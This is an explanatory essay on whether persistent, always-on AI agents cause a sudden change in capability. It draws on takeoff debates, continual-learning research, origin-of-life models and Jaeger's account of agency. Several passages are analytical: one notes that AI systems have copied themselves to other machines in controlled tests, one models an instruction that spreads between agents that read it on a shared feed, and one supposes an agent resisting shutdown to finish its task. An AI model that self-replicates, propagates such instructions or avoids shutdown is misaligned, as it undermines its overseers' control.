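Suppose a company could build an agent worth $10 billion a year in 2027. If an agent worth $5 billion a year was feasible in 2026, a rival would have had good reason to build it. The 2027 agent would then replace the 2026 one, so the world would gain an extra $5 billion a year, not the full $10 billion.

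Christiano drew a forecast about the whole economy from this. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Annual growth would then pass through about 19% on its way from 3% to 100%. His view is gradual only in the sense that smaller effects come before larger ones. It also fits the history of technology, in which large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception.

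### The jump from chimpanzees to humans

Humans seem to be a counterexample. They separated from chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and their brains are three or four times as large, yet humans build spacecraft, chimpanzees build nothing of the kind, and no slightly less capable ape built simpler spacecraft first.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology. It favoured individuals who left more offspring, and an ape that is slightly better at passing on knowledge gains little from it, because most of the benefit goes to others. An ability that isn't selected for can stay poor for a long time and then improve quickly once selection favours it. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so he expects an AI with a chimpanzee's general ability to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. A commenter defending him compares this to a physicist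 who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast. Her progress looks abrupt only if it is measured by algebra rather than by physics, which she was working on all along.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt takeoff, thinks it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. He argues that relatively few genetic changes turned an ape into a human, so small changes to a design can produce a very large gain in general ability, and AI developers could come across such a change too.

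Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, supplies a mechanism, which makes this reply much stronger. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the average length of a chain of copying is

$$L = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

At 90% accuracy a skill lasts for ten steps, at 95% for twenty and at 99% for a hundred. If a species' memory and attention improved steadily, culture would therefore become more useful at an ever faster rate, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. On this account, the jump comes from how culture works rather than from evolution having neglected it. One objection in the comments is that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually. Ngo accepts that his argument isn't conclusive.

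Ngo also doubts that developers are as different from evolution as Christiano thinks. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. If researchers overlook a good idea while computers keep getting faster, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Ngo put 50% on the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and 30% on the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If Christiano's argument needs both claims, and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he wasn't confident that such detailed questions captured what mattered.

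### What this implies for persistent agents

The comparison with chimpanzees is especially relevant to memory. Pope points out in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost and only their genes are passed on. He thinks the jump from ape to human had causes specific to evolution and is a bad guide to AI training. A request-response system resembles those animals because it loses everything at the end of each request, and a persistent agent's memory looks like the beginning of culture. But users could always save an answer and paste it into a later request, so persistence expanded an existing way to carry information forward. The step to continuous operation should therefore be smaller than the one from ape to human.

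Christiano's main condition clearly holds for persistent agents, because developers have been trying to build them since 2023. Worse versions did come first. AutoGPT appeared three years before Gemini Spark. ChatGPT agent and OpenClaw came in between, but ChatGPT agent needed a user to start every task, and OpenClaw attracted people willing to tinker.

However, Christiano's argument requires the earlier versions to be nearly as *valuable*, and AutoGPT had most of the design of a persistent agent but very little of the usefulness. Yudkowsky argues more generally that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect. An assistant that handles 95% of emails correctly may be worth almost nothing if its user has to check every one for mistakes, and in that case a steady fall in the error rate could make it valuable quite suddenly.

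The most relevant versions are therefore the ones just before and after agents became useful. If Karpathy is right that coding agents went from basically not working to basically working around a single month, their value, at least to programmers like him, rose much faster than we would expect from Christiano's argument. That would be evidence against smooth progress in usefulness, but not evidence that persistence caused the jump, because the change Karpathy describes was in the models.

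The argument also assumes that people use what they can build. OpenAI lets a Dot without an assignment read its user's apps but not change anything in them. If the company lifted that restriction for everyone at once, the amount of work that agents start on their own could jump without any new capability.

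## The view that the threshold is learning from experience

Suppose the contract agent's company loses a dispute because the agent overlooks void clauses. A junior lawyer would read the next contract differently, but the agent will repeat the mistake unless its input text includes the lesson. Some researchers therefore think that AI changes in kind when a system learns from experience, and that running continuously changes little on its own.

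### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton set out the main version of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. They argue that developers are running out of human-written data good enough to improve the best models, and that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know. They expect the next agents to learn mostly from data from their own actions, and think four things will set these agents apart.

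One part of this view is that experience comes in a stream. Today's systems mostly work in short episodes and carry little from one to the next. In a stream that lasts for years, a language tutor could adapt to one student, and an agent could take steps that only bring benefits months later.

The agents would also act in and observe their environment, instead of only exchanging text with a user. A scientific agent might read sensors, point a telescope or run a robotic arm.

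Silver and Sutton would base an agent's reward, the score that the learning process tries to raise, on the consequences of its actions. At present the reward often comes from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent rewarded for an expert's approval can't discover that a plan the expert dislikes works better. A health assistant's reward might instead combine its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would still choose the goal. A separate neural network could turn "improve my fitness" into a mix of signals and adjust the mix if the user was unhappy with the results.

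Finally, the agents would plan from experience. They would use a world model to predict the effects of their actions, and correct the model when a prediction fails. The health assistant could then estimate how its user's sleep would change after it recommended a gym or a podcast. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes some early work of this kind on robots, in which the world model responds during planning when, for instance, an object is lighter than expected.

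Silver and Sutton think continuous operation matters because an agent needs a stream of experience to learn from, but the stream is only one of their four conditions. Dots, Muse and Gemini Spark have something like a stream and can act through software, but they lack the rewards and the world model that Silver and Sutton also require.

The paper's main evidence is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows that learning from experience can go well beyond human examples, but it is little evidence about streams, because every proof is a separate problem with an exact verdict at the end. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type mastered simulators with clear rewards but never handled open-ended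 problems in the real world, and managing contracts is one of those problems.

They also don't require an agent's weights to change. In a footnote, they count adapting "in-context" as learning, so an agent that used its notes well enough could qualify. Sutton is stricter in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. When the interviewer points out that assistants already store memories of their users, Sutton answers, "Their weights never change." He thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

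Sutton and Javed base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. What a model learns in training is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. Javed's example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. It's hard to imagine a written note having the same effect.

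### Why new learning erases old skills

Developers could update a model's weights after every conversation if they wanted to. The trouble is what happens to everything else the model knows. A training step changes each weight $\theta_i$ in the direction that reduces the error $L$ on the current example:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The step size $\eta_i$ determines how far the weight moves. The formula has no term for skills that the current example doesn't involve, even though those skills may depend on the same weights.

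A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, and both weights are 1. It has already learned to give 1 for the input $(1, 0)$. Now it must learn to give 4 for $(1, 1)$ instead of 2. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so with equal step sizes both rise to 2. The new answer is right, but the model now gives 2 instead of 1 for $(1, 0)$, a loss of earlier learning that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

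Leaving $w_1$ at 1 and raising $w_2$ to 3 would have satisfied both examples. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three families of methods that could help a network find such solutions. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. Regularisation limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Dynamic architectures give the network extra capacity for each new skill.

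Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those sizes, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. In the two-weight model, a step size of zero for $w_1$ would prevent the forgetting. He would combine this with continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*, which keeps adding units with fresh random weights. Ordinary training has that random variety only at the start and gradually loses it. Javed doesn't think anyone can simply apply these methods to an existing model, because the model has to learn how to learn from the beginning, so Oak Lab would have to train a new one from scratch. The cure is still a research plan, and Sutton hopes to get the two ideas working together in the next couple of years.

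Even a model that forgot nothing would have very little to learn from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much. One company's contract disputes contain very little data by comparison.

### What the methods have achieved so far

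Some products already update a model's weights from use. Javed's example is the coding tool Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then makes one update from the whole batch. Large batches are the usual way to avoid forgetting, but a user who wants to teach the model something specific is then, as Javed puts it, competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn.

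The clearest figures come from *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), which studied models that predict when factory machines at Bosch need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and a model had to learn each new one while still working on the old ones. There was too much sensor data to store it all and retrain for each new configuration. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. So forgetting is manageable when a model has one well-defined thing to predict, but a language model has far more skills to lose, and nobody has a full list of them.

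Google's Nested Learning, published in 2025, divides a language model's network into parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts deal with the immediate context, slower ones pick up more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. This resembles Sutton's separate step sizes, applied to whole parts of the network. IBM reports that Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) and scored higher on common-sense questions. It also beat some rival designs at finding a single fact in a long text. None of these tests measures whether a model gets better at a job over months of use. Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, says the results don't solve the problem of forgetting. He also points out that success could weaken people's trust in models, which rests partly on today's models working the same way from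 day to day.

### How Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued since mid-2025 that continual learning is the main thing AI lacks. He has put dates on his expectations, which makes them useful for judging whether the third view predicts a jump.

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once continual learning was solved (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and found that they never improved the way his human editors did. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He expected the jump because many copies of a model could each learn a different job and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the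 economy. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

The same essay says that a broken early version would come first, because AI companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly. Patel therefore expected a jump in value and plenty of warning, which is close to Christiano's point that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

By December he had made the warning his main point. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he wrote that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its input text. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this ability could be powerful, and researchers are still improving it. He expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning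 might take another five to ten years. He didn't expect the first company to gain a lasting lead, because rivals would see how the feature worked and copy it within months.

Patel adds that the returns from deployment would probably diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the total learned might follow a power law. If the benefit grew with the number of agents as $n^{0.1}$ (an invented exponent), a thousand times as many agents would only double it. In the comments, one reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast replied that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job is worth far more than one that can do 90–99% of it. If so, learning could improve gradually and its value could still jump as AI became able to do the whole job. This would reconcile Patel's two essays, though he doesn't make the argument.

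Patel's dates changed more in 2026 than his view of learning did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects automated AI research to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build one that had it. He now thinks narrow systems could get very good at AI research because, as in mathematics, a program can check many of the results. A commenter on his June 2025 essay, who had helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, had similarly argued that automated research would bring flexible learning sooner than 2032.

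Patel still thinks the models' poor learning holds them back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. But if his new forecast is right, the decisive change will come before continual learning is solved, and human-like learning will be one result of that change.

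### Whether notes can do the same work

One reply to this view is that an agent doesn't need new weights if its notes are good enough. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes no breakthrough in continual learning and argues that long context windows, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation could still produce something that works like learning on the job.

Patel himself supplies some evidence for this. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but it starts making good ones after he has rewritten a few paragraphs. The weights haven't changed, so the text in the session is enough to produce the improvement. The improvement disappears when the session ends, but a harness could save the whole session and reload it, giving the model more than the saxophone students get. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning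 on the job*, from mid-2026, Patel considers fitting an employee's first six months into the context window. At his figure of 2,000 words an hour, 125 eight-hour working days come to two million words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is less than three times the capacity of a million-token window. But models already use long contexts badly, and much of what an employee learns isn't in the form of words.

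Summaries are shorter but omit details. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an optimisation the two had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. Finding the right note is also difficult. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude's memory for connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

Better engineering could fix both of these. A more basic limit is that a note only helps a model that can act on it. The note "Clauses like this one are void" will probably fix the contract agent's mistake, because the model already knows how to read a clause. *Why we need continual learning*, from the investment firm a16z, reports that some researchers think context is enough where the answer already exists somewhere, but that models need new weights for real discovery, security work against opponents,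 and knowledge too tacit to put into words. Patel also objects that even if notes are enough for one agent in one job, the lessons of millions of agents won't fit in any context window. He thinks that compressing them into weights would also help the model generalise.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's first essay, doubts there is a difference in kind here. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. In his view, current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but it is improving in both respects. He also thinks AI is limited on most useful tasks by something other than an inability to learn on the job.

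Researchers could test whether learning from experience requires updating a model's weights, or whether notes are enough, by giving two copies of one model the same job for six months. Both copies would have the best external memory available, but only one would also update its weights. Each month, researchers would test both on new tasks from the job, with the same budget, and on unrelated older tasks to check for forgetting. Experiments that add memory to a fixed model test only the copy that doesn't update its weights.

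If both copies improved equally, notes would be doing the work, and Sutton's stricter version of the view would be wrong for that job. If the copy with fixed weights levelled off while the other kept improving, researchers would still have to rule out that its notes were just badly written. In the notation used for model calls, with $\theta'$ for the updated weights, they would look for a text $m$ such that

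$$f_\theta(m \oplus x) \approx f_{\theta'}(x)$$

for new tasks $x$ from the job. If a serious search found no such text that fitted in the context window, the new weights would contain something that notes couldn't supply.

That would still only show that updating weights is better, but the third view also claims there is a threshold. To test for one, researchers could update the weights monthly, then weekly, then daily, and see whether the model's rate of improvement rises steadily or jumps.

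## Does the comparison with chemistry and biology hold?

The origin of life would be a poor model for a phase change in AI if life began gradually, or if it began abruptly because of something that persistent agents don't have.

Nobody knows how life began. *Emergence, Construction, or Unlikely?* (Bartlett and Wong, 2023) sorts the theories into three groups: an extremely unlikely event, step-by-step construction, and the natural outcome of many processes running in parallel. Bartlett and Wong point out that we have only one tree of life to study and can't rerun its beginning. So most of the evidence for a threshold comes from mathematical models and computer experiments.

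### Molecules that make one another

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that life began with autocatalytic sets. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. In an autocatalytic set, every reaction that makes a member has a catalyst that is also a member, and the whole set can form from a supply of simple "food" molecules. For example, A might speed up the reaction that makes B, B the reaction that makes C, and C the reaction that makes A, so that the set makes more of itself even though no molecule copies itself.

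In Kauffman's model, molecules are strings of 0s and 1s up to $n$ units long. Reactions join two strings or cut one in two, and each molecule has a small probability $p$ of catalysing any given reaction. Using the count of reactions that Solé and De Domenico (2025) give in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, each molecule catalyses on average

$$f = p\,(n-2)\,2^{n+1}$$

reactions. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, $f$ is about 0.4 for strings of up to 11 units, 0.8 for 12 and 1.8 for 13. In simulations with this value of $p$, autocatalytic sets go from rare to common at a length of about 12. The molecules don't become better catalysts. Longer strings simply allow so many more reactions that a small increase in variety is enough.

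According to *Origins of Life* (2017), Shneior Lifson objected that Kauffman's argument needs the level of catalysis to rise exponentially as the system grows. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later found that it only needs to rise in proportion to the length of the strings. *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (2013) reports their finding that between one and two catalysed reactions per molecule make an autocatalytic set very likely for strings of up to at least 50 units.

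The chemistry has a threshold at which the probability that an autocatalytic set exists somewhere in the network rises sharply. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) derives this threshold from the fact that extra catalysis can create a set but never destroy one. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set itself may be small. Kauffman had expected it to include nearly all the reactions, but *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) reports that sets in the model usually make up only a fraction of them.

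Kauffman and Roli (2025), in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, call the appearance of these sets a first-order phase transition, meaning one that happens in a jump, like boiling. They compare it to a random network in which a giant cluster emerges once there is more than one link for every two nodes. But that cluster grows from zero without a jump, so iron beginning to magnetise is a better comparison than boiling. With 10% more links than the critical number, the cluster contains about 18% of the nodes in a very large network.

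Chemists have made autocatalytic sets in the laboratory, including one of nine peptides (short chains of amino acids). Kauffman and Roli also report that researchers found such sets, made of small molecules, in the metabolism of all 6,700 bacteria and archaea they examined. The researchers found these sets by computer, and nobody has yet shown that they reproduce in a test tube. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) treats autocatalytic sets as probably necessary for life but not sufficient.

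### When copying takes over

In *The Emergence of Life as a First Order Phase Transition*, Mathis, Bhattacharya and Walker (2015) simulated a sealed container in which some molecules can copy themselves. It starts with 500 loose units of type 0 and 500 of type 1. Units join into chains, chains break at random, and any chain of at least seven units can copy itself if the loose units it needs are available. At first, nearly all the material is in single units and pairs. Then the system abruptly changes to a state in which copying dominates.

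Chains that can copy themselves exist in both states. In the first, random joining produces a few, which soon break up without much effect. In the second, the most successful copiers determine where the rest of the material goes. Mathis and colleagues therefore identify "life" in their model with selection among copiers rather than their presence. They tracked the change by measuring how much can be learned about the composition of the copiers from that of the loose units, and vice versa. In one version of the model, this measure fell from about 3.0 to 0.25. During the change, the system produced new sequences about a hundred times as fast as before.

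No rate or other setting changed just before the jump. The waiting times fitted an exponential distribution, as if the system had the same small chance of jumping at every moment. Many attempts failed. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C until an ice crystal happens to form. If AI had a transition of this kind, a long period without one would be weak evidence that none was coming. Mathis and colleagues leave open whether "phase transition" is more than a useful analogy for their result.

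In *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, programs began to copy themselves although nobody had written one that could. The experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move along the program, change a byte, copy a byte or repeat a step. In each round, called an epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and splits it again. Because the instructions and the data are in the same place, programs can overwrite themselves and their partners, though nothing rewards them for doing so.

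To detect a takeover, the researchers used a measure they call high-order entropy:

$$\text{high-order entropy} = H - \frac{C}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the information per byte that we would expect from how often each byte value occurs, $C$ is the size of the soup after compression, and $N$ is its size before. Random bytes hardly compress at all, so the two terms nearly cancel. If the soup consists of copies of one program, its bytes can still be varied, but the compressor needs to store the program only once, so the difference is large. The researchers ran each of the following versions 1,000 times:

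| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with occasional random mutations | 16,000 epochs | About 40% |
| Random programs, no mutations, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random programs, with mutations | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one handwritten self-copier | 128 epochs | 22% |

Most soups therefore didn't contain a successful copier at the start, and mutations weren't needed to produce one. A single copier often died out before it could spread. The language also mattered. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no self-copiers appeared even after billions of program runs. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 of the 64 bytes. When they put a working copier into the soup, it often took over quickly.

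Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues, from the same Google team, corrected this in *BFF* (2026). They built a detector that runs a program against random partners five times in a row and checks whether it still reproduces the same bytes. In the soup, where programs interact, the first copier appeared after 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing them so that half the bytes were working instructions took only 450,000, and one more adjustment reduced that to 94,000. Random drawing can therefore produce a copier faster than interaction does if the programs are drawn from a suitable mix of bytes, but a copier can't take over unless programs interact.

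So the measure jumps when copies spread, not when the first copier appears. How abrupt the jump is depends on which programs can interact. A program that doubles every epoch would fill a soup of 131,072 programs in 17 epochs. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours, the time to take over grew instead with the length of the grid's sides, which would be about 362 programs for a square grid of the same size.

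### How long a sequence copying can preserve

Copying also has a limit, which the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971. Suppose a sequence has $L$ units and each unit has a probability $u$ of being copied wrongly. The chance of a perfect copy is $(1-u)^L$. Suppose also that the correct sequence makes $s$ times as many copies as any faulty one. It can hold its place in the population only if its advantage makes up for its spoiled copies:

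$$s\,(1-u)^L > 1, \quad\text{or approximately}\quad L < \frac{\ln s}{u}$$

With an error rate of 1% and a tenfold advantage, the maximum length is $\ln(10)/0.01$, about 230 units. The advantage matters much less than the accuracy. Raising $s$ from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, while cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives the more common figure of 100 units at 1% error, which corresponds to an advantage of about 2.7.

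Researchers call this limit the error threshold, but nothing jumps there. In the simple model, the share of the population that has the correct sequence is

$$\frac{s(1-u)^L - 1}{s-1}$$

With the same values of $u$ and $s$, that share is 30% at 100 units, 4% at 200 and 1% at 220, and it reaches zero just below 230. Beyond that point, selection can no longer preserve the sequence, however many copies there are.

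The limit is also less sharp in more realistic models. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a formula that accounts for harmless copying errors. If half of all errors are harmless, the maximum length in the example doubles to about 460. Solé and De Domenico add that the threshold may become a gradual change when many different sequences do well.

The error threshold made the origin of life harder to explain. Accurate copying needs complex molecular machinery, but the instructions for that machinery are too long for inaccurate copying to preserve. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox. Living things somehow developed accurate copying anyway. *Viruses in astrobiology* puts the error rate per unit copied at between one in 10,000 and one in a million for RNA viruses, and at one in a billion or less for bacteria.

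An agent that keeps summarising its own notes also makes faulty copies. But Eigen's formula assumes a population in which correct copies multiply faster than faulty ones, and one agent's notes don't compete in this way.

### The case for a gradual beginning

The chemist Addy Pross sees chemical and biological evolution as a single continuous process. Most chemicals last because they don't react, but a population of self-copying molecules can last by making new copies as fast as the old ones break down. Pross calls this dynamic kinetic stability. Self-copying molecules already compete, so on his account natural selection acted on them before there were any cells, and biology is the same process in more complicated chemistry.

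This doesn't rule out an abrupt start. Mathis and colleagues found many signs of dynamic kinetic stability in their model, even though it changes abruptly. The principle can operate throughout while one of its effects appears suddenly.

A stronger reason to expect a gradual beginning is that life probably needed several separate innovations. Kauffman and Roli, who believe in a phase transition, think that sets of small molecules came first and later merged with sets of peptides and RNA, and that the genetic code developed from that combination. Each step could have been abrupt without any one of them being *the* change from chemistry to biology. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* treats the origin of life as a phase transition in the physicist's sense, but it also treats the spread of any useful mutation through a whole population as one, on a much smaller scale. If the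 term is that broad, someone who sees only incremental progress in AI could accept it too.

Some philosophers think life is a matter of degree. Christophe Malaterre has proposed describing systems by how far they have each of several features of life, instead of dividing them into living and non-living. A virus, for example, has genes and evolves, but it can't reproduce without a host cell. If life is a matter of degree, its features could still have appeared either quickly or slowly. An earthquake can ruin a building in a minute, even though it is hard to say exactly when a damaged building becomes a ruin. But on this view we should compare agents with organisms one feature at a time.

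### Which features of life agents have

Persistence isn't enough to make something alive. A candle flame can burn for hours while the gas in it changes constantly, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but people don't consider it alive.

| Feature | Candle flame | Bacterium | Persistent agent | What people supply for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Yes, while it has wax and air | Yes | Yes, as stored text and settings | Servers, electricity and money |
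| Self-maintenance | Partly, by melting more wax | Yes, it makes and replaces its own parts | A little, if it can correct its notes or code | The model, the hardware and most repairs |
| Boundary | None that it builds | A membrane that it makes and controls | A virtual machine and a set of permissions | The boundary and its enforcement |
| Reproduction | It can light another candle | It divides | Only if it has the means to start another agent | Usually the decision to make a copy, and a place to run it |
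| Heredity with variation | No | Yes, genes with occasional mutations | Partly, since copied notes and instructions can change | Most of the choice of which versions survive |

Persistence is the feature that agents most clearly have. They run only intermittently, but that doesn't separate them from organisms, because some bacteria form spores that stay inactive for years before growing again.

Agents do much less than living cells to maintain themselves. An agent may be able to fix a bug in its own harness, but it doesn't make the chips it runs on, and someone else usually writes the program that restarts it after a crash. Nor does an agent build its own boundary, as a bacterium does when it makes the membrane that controls what leaves the cell. Meta, for instance, built the Sentinel, which controls what a Muse agent can send to the internet.

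In controlled tests, some AI systems have copied themselves to other machines, but in ordinary use a company decides how many agents to run. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so agents differ mainly in the notes they write and the instructions people give them. Users and companies then keep the versions they like, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Breeding can still change animals a great deal.

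Adding continuous operation to a request-response system mostly affects the first row of the table. It gives the system a past that can influence what it does next, but not necessarily any of the other features. If copying and selection made the origin of life abrupt, as the computer models suggest, a single agent that runs for a year still lacks both.

### Jaeger's argument that algorithms are not agents

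The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks the missing part is more basic than copying. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no algorithm is an agent in the sense in which a bacterium is one. His main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism continually makes the parts that keep it going.
2. It therefore has a goal of its own, to stay alive, which nobody gave it.
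3. People supply an algorithm's instructions, its objective and the computer it runs on.
4. An algorithm therefore always acts on somebody else's behalf, and is not an agent in its own right.

Jaeger doesn't think keeping a process going is enough for the first step. Flames and hurricanes organise themselves, but a cell also builds the structures that direct its chemistry. Its enzymes help make the cell's parts, including more enzymes, and each structure depends on others that the cell has made. Kauffman and Roli base agency on the same property, which they call constraint closure. A car engine lacks it. The cylinder directs the expanding gas to push the piston, but the engine uses none of that work to build a cylinder.

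He also argues that computers, unlike cells, separate a program from the machinery that runs it. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different machines, and the program doesn't build any of them. In a cell, genes carry the instructions for enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes. If anything, a persistent agent is less like a cell than an ordinary program is, because a company can replace the agent's model, harness and server and keep its files.

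If Jaeger is right, continuous operation can't be the threshold, because an agent could run for a century and still have only goals that came from outside. He makes a similar point about larger models, writing that agency "is a matter of organization", not of size or scale.

The best reply also draws on that remark. If organisation is what counts, a system made of software should qualify as long as its organisation is right. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production, and says researchers have long known this. An agent that earned money, rented its own servers, repaired its code and trained its own replacement models would meet much more of his first condition than Dots or Muse do. It would still depend on chip factories and power stations, but organisms also depend on things they don't make. Many parasites can't live without a host, and people have to get vitamin C from food.

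Jaeger anticipates part of this. He thinks a simulation of a living system would probably not be alive, because its self-production would take place among symbols while the computer running it stayed as built. The self-copying programs are a good test of his position. Nobody gave them the goal of copying, and they rewrote themselves until some of them did it, so people don't specify everything a program ends up doing. But the programs never changed the rules for running instructions or the computer that ran them, so they support the reply about goals more than the reply about self-production.

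Jaeger's claims about ability have held up less well than his claims about organisation. In 2023 he wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or with problems that nobody has defined precisely. People now give always-on assistants vague instructions and get useful work back, at least some of the time. Jaeger could call this mimicry, since he allows that algorithms may beat people at particular tasks. But then his argument is about what agents are, and has little bearing on how much they can do or how suddenly that might change. An agent can spend months pursuing a goal that someone else gave it, and take steps that nobody foresaw.

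### What carries over to AI

Research on the origin of life supports one part of the phase-change view, because it provides worked examples of systems that change abruptly while their parts keep following the same rules.

It gives little support to the claim that persistence causes such a change in a single agent. The closest parallel to the soup of programs is a large group of agents that read and write in the same places, as on Moltbook. What could copy itself there is a piece of text, such as an instruction that leads each agent that reads it to post it again. Suppose an agent passes such a text on to $b$ new agents a day, on average, and keeps it in memory for $T$ days. Each copy then produces

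$$R = b\,T$$

new ones. If $R$ is below 1, the text dies out, and if it is above 1, the text can spread.

Persistence could determine whether the text spreads. With $b = 0.05$ (an invented figure), an agent that forgets the text after a day produces 0.05 new copies, and one that keeps it for 30 days produces 1.5. The critical value is 20 days, when each agent produces one new copy. The control parameter would be how long agents remember, and the order parameter would be the share of agents that carry the text. That share might grow from zero without a jump as memory lengthened past 20 days. Researchers could look for the spread with the kind of compression measure that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used, because a feed full of near-copies takes up much less space when compressed. A gradual increase in how long agents remember could then have an effect that no test of a single agent would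 predict.

The comparison is most misleading when it suggests that a system has a stake in its own survival because it keeps running. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself dies, so evolution has favoured bacteria that maintain themselves. A Dot keeps running because OpenAI restarts it, whether or not its own actions help. An agent might still try to avoid being shut down, for example because it couldn't otherwise finish its task, but whether it does has to be judged from its behaviour, not its uptime.

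## Can steady gains in reliability produce a threshold?

AI might also cross a threshold without gaining any of the features that made life begin. If each new model is slightly less likely to make an error at each step, long jobs could go from hopeless to routine even though only the error rate changes. Whether that counts as a threshold depends on whether an error ends the job, leads to more errors, or is repaired by the agent.

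### How run length depends on errors

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. The agent gets through $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)^n$. Half of all runs survive for

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

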